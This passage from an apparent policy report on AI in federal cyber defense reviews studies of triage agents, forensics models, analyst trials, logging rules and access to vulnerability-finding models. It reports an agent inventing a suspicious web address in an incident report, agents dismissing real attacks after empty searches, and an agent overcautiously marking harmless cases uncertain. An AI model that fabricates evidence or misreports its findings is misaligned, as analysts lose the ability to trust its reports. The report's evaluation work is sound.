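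A better detector could save the same time without that loss. If it wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of harmless events instead of 0.1 percent, analysts without a filter would receive about 100 false alerts a day and all 9.9 true ones.

A filter may lose more than the assumed 5 percent of true alerts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested LLM filters in a simulated company of 200 people whose systems were modeled on Google's published descriptions of its own. The detectors found 39 of 73 attacks and raised about 33 false alerts a day. Two Gemini models each removed around 90 percent of the false alerts, as in the example. But one closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31 percent), and the other did so for 17 (44 percent). At those rates, the filter in the example would lose three or four attacks a day.

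Canale then improved the detectors and limited which alerts the model could close. Alerts above a set risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it reported high confidence. Over three simulated runs, Gemini 4 cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and lost none of the 127 attacks that the detectors had found. In three later runs it lost four of 128. The detectors now missed more attacks than the model did, overlooking 82 of the 209 in the first three runs. The complete system found 88 percent of the kinds of attack that Canale had tuned its rules for, but 17 percent of other kinds.

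The simulation had about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real organization of that size would face, so its exact rates will not hold elsewhere. The comparison between the two designs is more useful and favors fixed limits on what a model may close.

Agents that gather their own evidence can also dismiss alerts caused by real attacks. Tsegai and colleagues gave agents 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity and let them search the logs. Of those alerts, 225 were caused by an attack. They tested five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Every design missed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70 percent.

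About a third of the misses came in investigations where no search returned any records. An agent may search the wrong hour or the wrong machine, find nothing, and treat this as a sign that the alert is harmless. Having an agent review its own answer did not help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

The researchers then built a system that divides the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and cost about 11 cents an alert, or roughly $110 a day for the alerts in the example above. It sent 18 percent of all alerts to analysts, more than any of the simpler designs did.

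The test was easier than it appears from these figures. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The new system also missed all three alerts from a scan of network services and one of the two alerts from the attacker gaining higher privileges. A second test used more varied attacks and is better evidence for the design, though it included only 20 attack alerts. The system caught 19 of them.

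AI systems scored well on other benchmarks. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognized 97.1 percent of 475 real incidents and rejected 73.4 percent of 319 false alarms. The paper lists rates of 85 to 90 percent and 70 to 80 percent, respectively, for experienced analysts, but those ranges come from general operating data, not from analysts working through the same cases. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 34 of 35 alerts correctly in one data set, but the alert it misjudged was one of only five attacks.

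### Threat hunting and incident response

A hunting tool searches stored logs, usually starting from a lead supplied by the analyst, such as a report on how a certain group breaks in. The model turns the lead into searches, reads the results and follows the evidence to other accounts and machines. The analyst receives a list of suspicious events with an explanation of how they connect, or a new rule for detecting the same technique in future.

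Models do much better when they are told what to look for. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that drafts detection rules from threat reports with 92 percent precision (the share of its output that was correct) and 98 percent recall (the share of the correct answers that it found). The survey also describes a test in which agents had to find the times of malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints, and leading models failed badly. This matters for agencies because the intruders that threat hunters most want to find are often ones that no report has described yet.

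Models also do well at answering specific questions about a known attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested them on a public training exercise from Splunk, which sells log-analysis software. The exercise has 31 scored questions about two attacks on a fictional company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 percent of the points, at about 31 cents per attempt at a question. A year earlier, the best model in *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), a different set of questions based on logs from Microsoft cloud services, scored 0.606 out of 1.

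Part of the Splunk score probably reflects memory, because the exercise has been public since 2017. When Kassianik and colleagues took away the logs and all other tools, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50 percent of the points. Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6 percent without the logs and 88.4 percent with them, so its score is better evidence of investigative skill. For most questions, the researchers also gave the models the answers to earlier questions, which a real investigator would have to find.

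Two other results from this study are useful to buyers. Doubling the spending limit for one model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, raised its score by less than one point, because the model ran more searches but didn't find better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91.4 to 78.8 percent between two sets of runs made before and after a change in the researchers' account status. The researchers could not tell whether the account change, the provider's systems or something else caused the drop. An agency that tests a model once may therefore get different results from the same model a few weeks later.

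In incident response, the tool takes in an alert and the evidence around it, then recommends or carries out a step such as disconnecting a machine. The main attraction is speed, since attackers can sometimes steal data within minutes. In *PocketAgents* (2026), which tested agents in a small simulated network, the first blocked connection came 26 to 76 seconds after the first request to the model.

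Canale compared automatic containment with a system in which a person reviewed every alert. The automatic system was faster, with a median time of 8.9 minutes compared with 28.7 for human review, but it contained fewer attacks, 17 compared with 32. About two of its 16 daily actions affected legitimate activity. An agency could combine the two approaches by automating actions that are easy to reverse, such as blocking one outside address, and requiring human approval for those that would interrupt a public service.

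### Digital forensics and investigations

Forensic tools take in a copy of a machine's disk or detailed records of what each program did, along with any alerts from the time of the attack. The model looks for how the attacker got in, what they changed or stole, and any hidden ways back in. The analyst receives a timeline or report, sometimes with a repair plan.

The amount of data makes this difficult. In one five-minute scenario from Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues' *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), a test machine produced 1.2 million lines of records. Software reduced these to about 5,200 lines, each showing which program did what to which file or address. The researchers then gave the models 400 lines at a time, so a model could miss an attack whose traces fell in different batches.

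Anand and colleagues tested five models from 2025 on 51 scenarios, some from their own machines and some from a data set from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the DARPA data, GPT-5 found both cases of data theft with no false alarms. Lateral movement, in which an attacker goes from one machine to another, was much harder to detect, and the best model found only 7 of 19 instances. Models also tended to mistake harmless activity for attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 116 of 145 batches of harmless records, compared with 12 for GPT-5. Unusual file names and large amounts of activity often triggered these false alarms. When the models identified a real attack, their explanations were mostly accurate.

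Newer models also have gaps, especially in cleaning up after an attack. For *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) hacked ten cloud servers and copied their disks. They gave 23 models the copies, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and asked for an account of the attack and a repair plan. Experts had defined 280 points for the reports to cover, and three other AI models graded the reports. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, averaging 72.4 percent, but no model found and fixed everything on any of the servers.

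Models were good at explaining problems that an alert had already pointed to and weaker at finding others on the disk. On average they found 75 percent of the items about the intrusion itself, but only 59 percent of those about how the attacker could get back in. They often suggested the obvious first repair and left out the rest. An incomplete repair can undo all the other work, because an attacker needs only one remaining way in. A model's repair plan is a reasonable first draft, but an investigator should still search the disk for anything it missed.

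AI-written incident summaries also need checking. Banstola and colleagues cite an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by an LLM often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts wrote with the LLM could take less effort and be easier to read.

There is less evidence on these defensive uses than on hacking. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, found fewer benchmarks for cyber defense than for attack.

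### Studies of analysts working with AI

Benchmarks test the software alone, but in most SOCs an analyst reads its output and decides what to do. The most rigorous test of this arrangement is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) by Bono, a Microsoft employee. It studied a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious.

The trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group had no AI help. Another saw the emails with the likely attacks first, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. The third saw the emails in the same order but did not know an AI had sorted them.

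Bono calculated that analysts with the agent find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83 percent of the gain comes from letting the agent close emails it considers safe without anyone reading them. The analysts in the trial did read them, and Bono later calculated how much time skipping them would have saved. The 6.5 figure is also based on an agent that makes no mistakes. With an agent that missed one malicious email in five, and a larger share of malicious emails, the figure was 3.1.

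Bono planted errors to see how analysts react to them. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email safe, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for those without AI. Analysts showed less trust when the agent called an email malicious, and spent more time on those emails. Excessive reliance on AI was also a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which reports interviews with 25 people who work in SOCs.

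Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent considers safe has little benefit, because they tend to agree with it. Leaving those emails out saves time but removes the last chance to catch the agent's misses. An agency could instead give analysts a random sample of them without the agent's verdicts. Sampling works better for reported emails than for network alerts because a larger share of the emails is malicious. At the error rates used in the trial, one in 20 of the emails the agent called safe was malicious, so a sample of 100 would contain about five malicious emails.

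A much smaller trial showed similar benefits without a commercial product. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh (2025) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested an assistant that learns from earlier investigations which background information is worth checking. With the assistant, 13 people who were not security experts judged alerts 21 percent more accurately and 24 percent faster. Experienced analysts may gain less, since they already know what to check.

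Field studies measure results in daily work, but their comparisons are weaker. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), an earlier Microsoft study, found that organizations resolved incidents about 30 percent faster three months after adopting the company's Security Copilot. But these organizations had chosen to adopt it and may have been improving their security in other ways at the same time.

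In the university study by Banstola and colleagues, six analysts used the agent on 108 live cases of their choice from late April to the end of July 2026. They reused at least part of its text in 98 final reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 72 cases and kept its recommendation in 74. The agent was often too cautious. It called 40 cases uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same service for reaching a device from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up this service on their own equipment, but the agent had no source for that information.

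The agent also made a few clear errors. In one report it invented a suspicious web address, which the analyst discovered only by asking where it came from. Analysts hardly used the agent at first, but they used it more after the researchers added screenshots of the original evidence, which let them check a claim without repeating the search.

The researchers estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30 to 50 percent of their time. With the agent, one analyst took a median of 9.9 minutes per case, compared with that analyst's estimate of 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Another took 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, but had estimated 8 minutes by hand for a routine case and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The real saving could be larger, because the recorded times include interruptions, or smaller, because nobody timed the manual work and the analysts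 may have picked cases that suited the agent.

### How far the results apply to federal networks

No known study from 2025 or 2026 has measured an AI agent's performance on a civilian agency's live network. The main studies used other data, and several involved companies that sell security products or AI models.

| Study | Data | Organizations involved |
|---|---|---|
| Bono | Emails reported by Microsoft employees | Microsoft, which sells the tool |
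| Banstola and colleagues | Live cases at a university | University of South Florida and Cyber Florida; funded by the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Public recordings of attacks | Virginia Tech, North Carolina State University and Google |
| Anand and colleagues | Test machines and DARPA data | University of Chicago, University of California, Berkeley, and Google |
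| Wang and colleagues | Ten hacked cloud servers | Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Kassianik and colleagues | A public training exercise | Splunk, which supplied the data |
| Canale | A simulated company and public logs | None; independent researcher |

Canale's study includes the closest thing to a federal test, which used 58 days of real login records from the Department of Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory. The records, published in 2015, contain more than a billion events, including simulated attacks by authorized testers. Even when Canale allowed 100 false alerts a day, the detectors raised only one correct alert, which covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. First-time logins to a machine are a common sign of an intruder, but legitimate users at the laboratory made so many of them that the attacks did not stand out.

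Canale had only login records from Los Alamos, with no lists linking people to devices. An agency that can combine several kinds of records should do better. In the simulation, removing the device list alone raised false alerts by 64 percent. Incomplete lists of machines, one of the gaps officials discussed at the March meeting, could therefore give agencies many more false alerts.

When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, the share of attacks found within a limit of ten false alerts a day fell from 62 to 32 percent. A large department therefore cannot assume that a tool piloted at one office will work as well across all of them, unless the department also hires more analysts or improves its detectors.

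The error rates are unlikely to carry over to federal agencies, because the same event can mean different things on different networks. The remote-access service that was harmless on the university's network would be more worrying at an agency that bans personal equipment. An agent that had learned from the university's analysts to close such alerts would make a serious mistake there. Each agency therefore has to supply its own rules and local knowledge before it relies on an agent's verdicts.

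## The shared monitoring and log data that the tools depend on

The AI tools that companies showed OMB in March work from records an agency already keeps. Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) shows which devices, accounts and weaknesses an agency has, and event logs record what happened on those devices. Auditors have found gaps in both, and in May 2026 OMB replaced its logging rules.

### Why a missing record defeats both AI and people

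In this hypothetical case, an attacker buys the password of an employee at a benefits agency. The attacker logs in during office hours from an address near the employee's home, opens 300 case files in four minutes, and copies them to an online storage service that staff use every day.

| Record | Did the agency keep it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remote logins | Yes | A normal login from a nearby address |
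| Files opened on the server | No | 300 files in four minutes, when the employee usually opens a dozen a day |
| Outgoing connections | Yes | A connection to a familiar storage service |

The agency did not keep the record that contained the only unusual event. An anomaly detector gives the login and the connection low scores as a result, and a better model would do the same.

Six months later, the police find some of the files for sale. An investigator can work out roughly when the theft happened but not which files the attacker took. If the account could open the files of 40,000 people, the agency may have to warn all of them. An AI forensic tool has the same two records, so it can't identify the stolen files either. It may do worse than the investigator if it treats a search with no results as evidence that nothing happened, as agents did in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues.

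Some attackers "live off the land", which means they use programs already built into a system. They may install no malicious file for a scanner to find, so a log of the commands they ran may be the best evidence. CISA (2024) cited living off the land as a reason to maintain effective logging when it released guidance with Australian and other partners.

Agencies sometimes lack logs because their contracts don't include them. For example, access to some Microsoft cloud logs used to depend on the customer's license. In 2024, after a trial with a few agencies, Microsoft opened these logs to every agency that used its audit product. According to CISA, it also raised the default storage period from 90 to 180 days.

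### How CDM collects its data

CDM began in 2012. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), an audit of the program, describes how information moves through it:

1. Contractors install tools on an agency's network that find its devices and the software on them. Other CDM tools cover user accounts and their access rights.
2. The tools send their findings to a collection point, where software compares them with what the agency expects, such as the security settings each device should have.
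3. The results go to the agency's dashboard, which alerts staff to critical problems.
4. A federal dashboard, run by CISA, queries the agency dashboards and gives CISA and OMB a view across civilian agencies.

This inventory helps an AI tool interpret an alert, as Canale's simulation showed. But an inventory mainly describes the state of a network, so a tool also needs logs to find out what an intruder did.

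OMB requires agencies to report at least 90 percent of government-furnished equipment through CDM. For its audit, GAO surveyed 23 large civilian agencies about the program.

| Answer from agency officials | Agencies, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| CDM helped reduce exposure to attack | 22 |
| CDM improved incident response at least somewhat | 14 |
| The agency had not fully implemented the network security and data protection parts | 21 |
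| The agency had problems combining data or with its quality | 20 |
| The hardware inventory had problems, such as duplicate devices | 16 |
| The agency had difficulty with continuing costs | 15 |

The first two rows are opinions and do not show how many attacks CDM stopped. The reports of bad data are more specific. Officials at seven agencies said they had to correct CDM data by hand for their annual security reports, and three of those agencies had to do it every time. An AI tool reads the same data without anyone correcting the errors first. If one laptop appears as two devices, for example, the tool may treat an ordinary login as coming from a machine the employee has never used.

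GAO recommended that CISA set milestones for fixing data quality. The Department of Homeland Security replied that this is daily work and does not suit milestones. That is partly fair because networks change every day, but the department could still publish quarterly error rates to show whether the data is improving.

GAO also asked for clearer guidance, wider CISA access to agencies' device-monitoring tools, and a cloud strategy that includes the resources needed to carry it out. As of May 2026, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open. In July, GAO told the homeland security secretary that several agencies had not fully adopted CDM, according to ExecutiveGov.

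CISA officials told GAO that they also planned to pilot an AI product for CDM with one agency in early 2025. No results are known.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that CDM has often put compliance scores ahead of live defense. It wants CDM to become the government's central platform for monitoring and coordinated defense. That would be a much larger job than keeping an inventory, and the audit suggests that CISA should fix the inventory first.

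### Who pays for CDM

Homeland Security pays to install CDM tools, and agencies then pay to run and maintain them. GAO earlier estimated the program's total cost through 2031 at around $10 billion.

The administration requested $410 million for CDM in fiscal 2026, an increase of $66 million, according to GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2026 Budget Request Highlights*. In May 2026 OMB approved $302.6 million for CDM in CISA's procurement account. The two figures may not be comparable, because the request could include operating costs paid from another account. A January spending agreement also included $20 million for hiring at CISA. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported that five programs would split the money equally, so CDM's share would be $4 million.

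CDM's funding for fiscal 2027 is unclear. Cybersecurity Dive reported a proposed increase of $66 million for CDM purchases, but AFCEA, an association for defense and security technology, reported a cut of $69 million to CISA's whole procurement account. The two figures are hard to reconcile because together they imply a $135 million cut to the rest of the account, which came to only about $84 million in 2026. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA has also started a yearlong review of its capabilities. The review could change what CISA offers agencies.

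### Replacing duplicate agency tools with shared services

Duffy's plan to review redundant products could affect, for example, an agency that pays for its own vulnerability scanner when CDM offers one that does the same job. If the agency switched to the CDM scanner, it could spend the money elsewhere, and its data would be easier to compare with other agencies' data.

In FedScoop's account, Duffy did not order agencies to give up any product or name any he considered redundant. CDM also lets agencies use their own tools if they meet its requirements, and officials at four agencies told GAO they used their own for incident response.

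Group purchasing lowers the price of CDM tools, but switching to them does not always save money. Thirteen of the 23 agencies complained about the rising cost of operating CDM. An agency should therefore compare costs over several years, including those after Homeland Security stops paying.

A second product can also be useful, because two detectors may catch different attacks. If every agency depends on the same product, one flaw can expose them all, as happened with SolarWinds. Before dropping a tool, an agency can test it and the shared tool on the same simulated attacks and count the attacks that only the old tool catches. If it finds none after many varied attacks, the old tool is probably redundant.

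### The 2021 rule on event logs

An event log is a record of significant activity on a system, such as a login, a deleted file or a change in someone's access rights. Investigators of the SolarWinds attack needed such records to find out where the intruders had been. In August 2021, OMB issued Memorandum M-21-31, which set out what agencies must log and how long they must keep the records.

The memorandum ranked types of log by importance and set four tiers, from EL0 ("not effective") to EL3. According to OMB, the requirements that an agency and all its components had to meet to reach EL1 included consistent timestamps, tamper protection for logs, and access for CISA and the FBI. The usual storage period was 30 months, according to a comparison with the current rule in Splunk's *M-26-14*.

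Agencies also had to copy the traffic on their networks, known as packet capture, and keep the copies for 72 hours. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) observed that the copies did not always justify their cost, because few agencies discover a breach that quickly. By December 2022, CISA was advising agencies to start with the systems that mattered most. CISA's *Extensible Visibility Reference Framework (eVRF) Program Guidebook* (2022) set out a draft method for mapping what each security product records and where the gaps are.

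Agencies had until August 2023 to reach the top tier, and GAO found that 20 of 23 missed the deadline. The agencies blamed staff shortages, technical problems and limits on sharing threat information, according to Federal News Network.

### What M-26-14 requires

On 22 May 2026, OMB replaced the 2021 rule with Memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. It directs agencies to set priorities according to risk and gives them two objectives. The first is continuous event monitoring, and the second combines threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics. These objectives match the uses of AI that companies had demonstrated at the White House two months earlier.

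The minimum requirements cover every agency system, including those that contractors run:

- Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.
- The agency's top-level SOC must have ready access to the logs, wherever the agency stores them.
- Every log needs an accurate timestamp, so that analysts can put events from different machines in order.
- The logs must show who did what, which network addresses were involved, and which data someone opened, changed or destroyed.
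- They must also show changes to access rights and equipment, and generate automatic alerts.

The requirement on opened data covers the record that was missing from the benefits agency.

A detection tool can use "searchable" data immediately, while "retrievable" data needs some preparation first, such as moving it out of an archive. The difference matters for slow attacks. SolarWinds customers received the malicious update from about March 2020, nine months before investigators disclosed it. Under the current minimum, logs from the first days of such an attack would still exist, but an AI tool that searched only the live logs would miss them.

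The memorandum also grades each system from level 0 to level 4. The grade depends partly on the share of devices in a central inventory and the share of those devices that have usable logs. Multiplying the minimum shares required for a level gives the smallest share of all devices that must have usable logs at that level.

| Level | Devices in the inventory | Inventoried devices with usable logs | All devices with usable logs | Deadline |
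|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% | 18 December 2026 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 16 February 2027 |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 6 July 2027 |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 90% | None |

A system can therefore reach level 3 while almost a fifth of its devices have no usable logs. If a tool catches 90 percent of attacks on devices with logs, and attackers choose devices at random, it will catch about 73 percent of all attacks. Real attackers may prefer devices without usable logs, which would lower that percentage.

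The memorandum is inconsistent about how long agencies must store logs. It sets a minimum of six months of searchable logs, but level 3 requires only three months, and the six-month figure first appears at level 4. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) advises agencies to plan for six months, because they must meet the minimum even if they earn a good grade. Barmettler's company sells help with the new rule, but this reading matches the memorandum's text.

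### CISA's guidance and the agencies' plans

The deadlines run from 20 August 2026, when CISA published its Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to designing a logging system. That was the last day OMB had allowed. Agencies then had until 18 November to send their logging plans to OMB and CISA (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*). There is no known public information on how many did so.

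CISA warns in the guide that a connected log source can still be useless in an emergency. The data may arrive late, lack important details or have unreliable timestamps, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. An agency could have hundreds of connected sources and still have trouble reconstructing an attack. A better check than counting sources is to simulate an attack and see whether analysts can trace it from the logs.

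The guide also recommends that agencies treat an AI tool's output as an interpretation, keep it linked to the original record, and have a person review actions with serious consequences. Barmettler adds that agencies should log the AI systems themselves, including the instructions they receive, their answers and the actions of any agents. Without those logs, an agency could not tell whether an attacker had manipulated its security tool.

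Operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and heating systems, may be the hardest to cover. Some of these devices cannot produce logs, so agencies have to monitor the network traffic around them. Starks (2026) reports in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that auditors say agencies have not met existing security requirements for this equipment. A coalition wants CISA to issue a binding directive on operational technology.

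### Cost under the old rule, gaps under the new one

OMB says storing vast amounts of data without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Hemant Baidwan, a former acting CISO at Homeland Security who now works for Knox Systems, called the change "a practical reset" that agency CISOs had wanted. Chris Henderson, CISO of the security company Huntress Labs, said the old rule listed what to log without considering how critical each system was. Both spoke to GovCIO Media & Research for *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security*.

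Henderson also warned that, under the new approach, an agency may collect too little from a system that it considers unimportant but that an attacker can easily enter. Attackers often break into a minor system first and move from there to a valuable one, so the early evidence may be on the minor system. M-26-14 partly reduces this risk by applying its minimum to every system, but its grades allow partial coverage, which weakens that protection.

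Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that OMB canceled the old rule immediately, before CISA had written the new guidance. "Moving from that to nothing is not ideal," Leiserson, who worked in the Biden White House, told CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026). Leiserson expected the gap to give agencies a reason to neglect logging for six months or more. The plans were due 180 days after the cancellation, and the first grades are due 210 days after it. Nobody has shown that agencies stopped collecting logs in the meantime, but OMB could have avoided the risk by keeping the old rule until August.

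The missed deadlines of 2023 show that the old rule was not working as OMB intended. Too much data may not have been the main cause, since agencies also blamed staffing and technical problems. Storing logs for less time will reduce costs, but it will not give agencies the engineers they need to connect old systems and fix broken log feeds. Henderson also doubted that many agencies could quickly find money for new storage and AI licenses, because federal budgets move slowly.

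AI can search more data than a human team can, which makes a large store of logs more useful than it was in 2021. But running a model over every log costs money, so agencies still have to choose. The most useful logs to keep are probably those that would show which accounts an intruder used and which data they took.

### Central storage or AI that goes to the data

Federal log data can stay divided both within departments and between them. A department may have a dozen bureaus with their own systems. M-26-14 deals mainly with the division within departments. It allows a department to gather its logs in one place, leave them with the bureaus and give its main SOC access, or combine the two approaches.

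Pooling agencies' logs makes it easier to spot an attack spread thinly across many networks. For example, an attacker might use one address to try four stolen passwords at each of 25 agencies, and fail every time. If each agency raises an alert only after 20 failed logins from one address, none of them would raise one. A tool with all the logs would count 100 failures from that address.

A central store is also expensive and attractive to attackers, and some agencies hold data that the law restricts. CISA's guide warns that central storage can delay data, strip out context and create a single point of failure. It also advises against keeping logs only in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers and analyzes them. If the SIEM shortens a record on arrival and the agency keeps no other copy, the agency can't recover the missing details.

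The alternative is to search the logs where they are. In the password attack, a tool at each agency could search for the suspicious address and return only a count. This works well when someone already knows the address, but in the example nobody does. Each agency would therefore have to share a small amount of data all the time, such as a list of addresses with failed logins, and a central tool could then add up the counts. This mixed design would probably suit the government best, since it provides a view across agencies while the full logs, which hold most of the sensitive data, stay in place.

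Agencies would still need to record events in compatible ways. Michael Freeman of the security company Armis told GovCIO Media & Research that AI agents can quickly adapt CISA's detection rules to an individual agency's systems. That could reduce the work, but Freeman gave no measurements. A wrongly adapted rule may also miss attacks without producing an error message.

Current arrangements are better suited to investigating a suspected attack than to discovering one. Under M-26-14, agencies must give logs to CISA and the FBI on request once a compromise is known or suspected. In the password attack, no agency suspects a compromise, so nobody requests the logs.

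CISA's Persistent Access Capability program also gives it a direct view into agencies' tools for monitoring laptops and servers. By March 2025, only five of the 23 large agencies had fully joined and another five had partly joined. CISA cannot force the others to take part, and in May 2026 it was still talking to those that had not joined.

A shared log-analysis service could help small agencies that cannot afford a SIEM or the people to run it. SamSearch's *OMB Updates Cybersecurity Event Logging Requirements for Federal Agencies* lists free SIEM services from CISA, but M-26-14 itself does not mention such a service and offers only technical support and advice. A small agency should not count on the service in its logging plan unless CISA confirms it.

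## Using advanced models to find software flaws, and fixing them in time

In September 2025, Duffy hoped that AI could find vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker misuse a program) across a very large number of government systems at once. There was little evidence that it could, and CISA's trial in 2023 and 2024 had found that AI sometimes added very little to the tools its analysts already had.

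In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview. The Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* reports that testers had used the model to find critical bugs that normally only the world's best hackers can uncover. Agencies now had to consider who would be allowed to use such a model and whether anyone could fix the flaws as fast as it found them.

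### What a model adds to ordinary scanning

A conventional scanner, like those in CDM, checks which version of each program a machine runs and compares it with a public list of known flaws, each identified by a CVE ID. The scanner is fast and inexpensive, but it cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported.

A model can look for unreported flaws by reading a program's code. Suppose a benefits website puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. The model may detect this, write an input that should return another person's records, and try it on a copy of the site. If the test returns those records, it confirms the flaw. Models can also suggest how an attacker might combine several weaknesses. Human defenders review the results, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

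Scanning a live network can interrupt a public service, a risk that scanning a copy of the code avoids. Live scanning also gives the model access to the network, so an agency has to approve the tool's security first.

### How CISA got access to Mythos

A separate dispute with Anthropic complicated agencies' access to Mythos from the start. In February 2026 the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to remove its tools from their networks within six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*. In March a judge blocked the ban.

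Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to selected organizations so they could fix their own systems first. It also briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on the model's risks and benefits, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on 7 April.

A week later Greg Barbaccia, then the federal CIO, sent an email titled "Mythos Model Access" to technology and security chiefs at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, among others. He wrote that OMB was working on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He gave no date and did not promise access.

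After the email became public, an OMB spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW on 17 April that "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies" and that no policy process was under way. Barbaccia had written only of a possible release, so this was compatible with the email. But a security chief who read both statements would not have known whether to prepare for the model.

Some agencies obtained Mythos anyway. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was using it in April despite the Pentagon's own designation. CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, was not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although more than 40 companies and organizations were testing the model by then. Some of the companies CISA advises therefore had more access than it did.

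The confusion lasted into June. Agency technology leaders said they had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). A day later, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) described talks about having CISA use the model to scan other agencies' networks. CISA received full access at about that time, but a US official told Defense One that the national cyber director's office had not yet set clear limits on how CISA should use it.

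Soon after CISA received Mythos Preview, a government order showed how easily access to advanced models could be lost. On 13 June, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic was disabling two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the government placed export controls on them, citing national security. The shutdown ended around the start of July. Mythos Preview was a separate product.

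By early July, CISA had used Mythos to find a large number of vulnerabilities in government code, according to two sources in a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. Reuters could not establish how much code the agency had searched or how serious the flaws were. Severity matters because a single flaw that exposed a tax database would be more important than a thousand trivial bugs.

In December 2026 agencies have more models to choose from. Kelley reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have been available to them since August. OpenAI has since released the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and lets cybersecurity organizations apply for access, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). No known public list shows which civilian agencies use any of these models to search for flaws.

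The dispute with Anthropic is also unresolved. A federal court in California found one Pentagon designation unconstitutional in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). CISA used Mythos during the dispute, so the conflict did not rule out civilian use. Even so, an agency that builds a pilot around one company's model should test a second model on the same code, in case it loses access to the first.

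### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2 covers defending computer systems, and section 3 covers new AI models. The dates below follow from the order's deadlines of 30 or 60 days.

| Part of the order | Who must act | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
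| 2(a) and 2(b) | The Committee on National Security Systems and the secretary of war | Prioritize the defense of national security and military systems | 2 July |
| 2(c) | Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives and other guidance to protect civilian systems | 2 July |
| 2(d) | Treasury, with the national cyber director, NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | 2 July |
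| 2(e) | OMB | Look for existing grant money for developers of AI vulnerability detection | 2 July |
| 2(f) | Office of Personnel Management | Expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| 3 | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with other offices | Create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers | 1 August |

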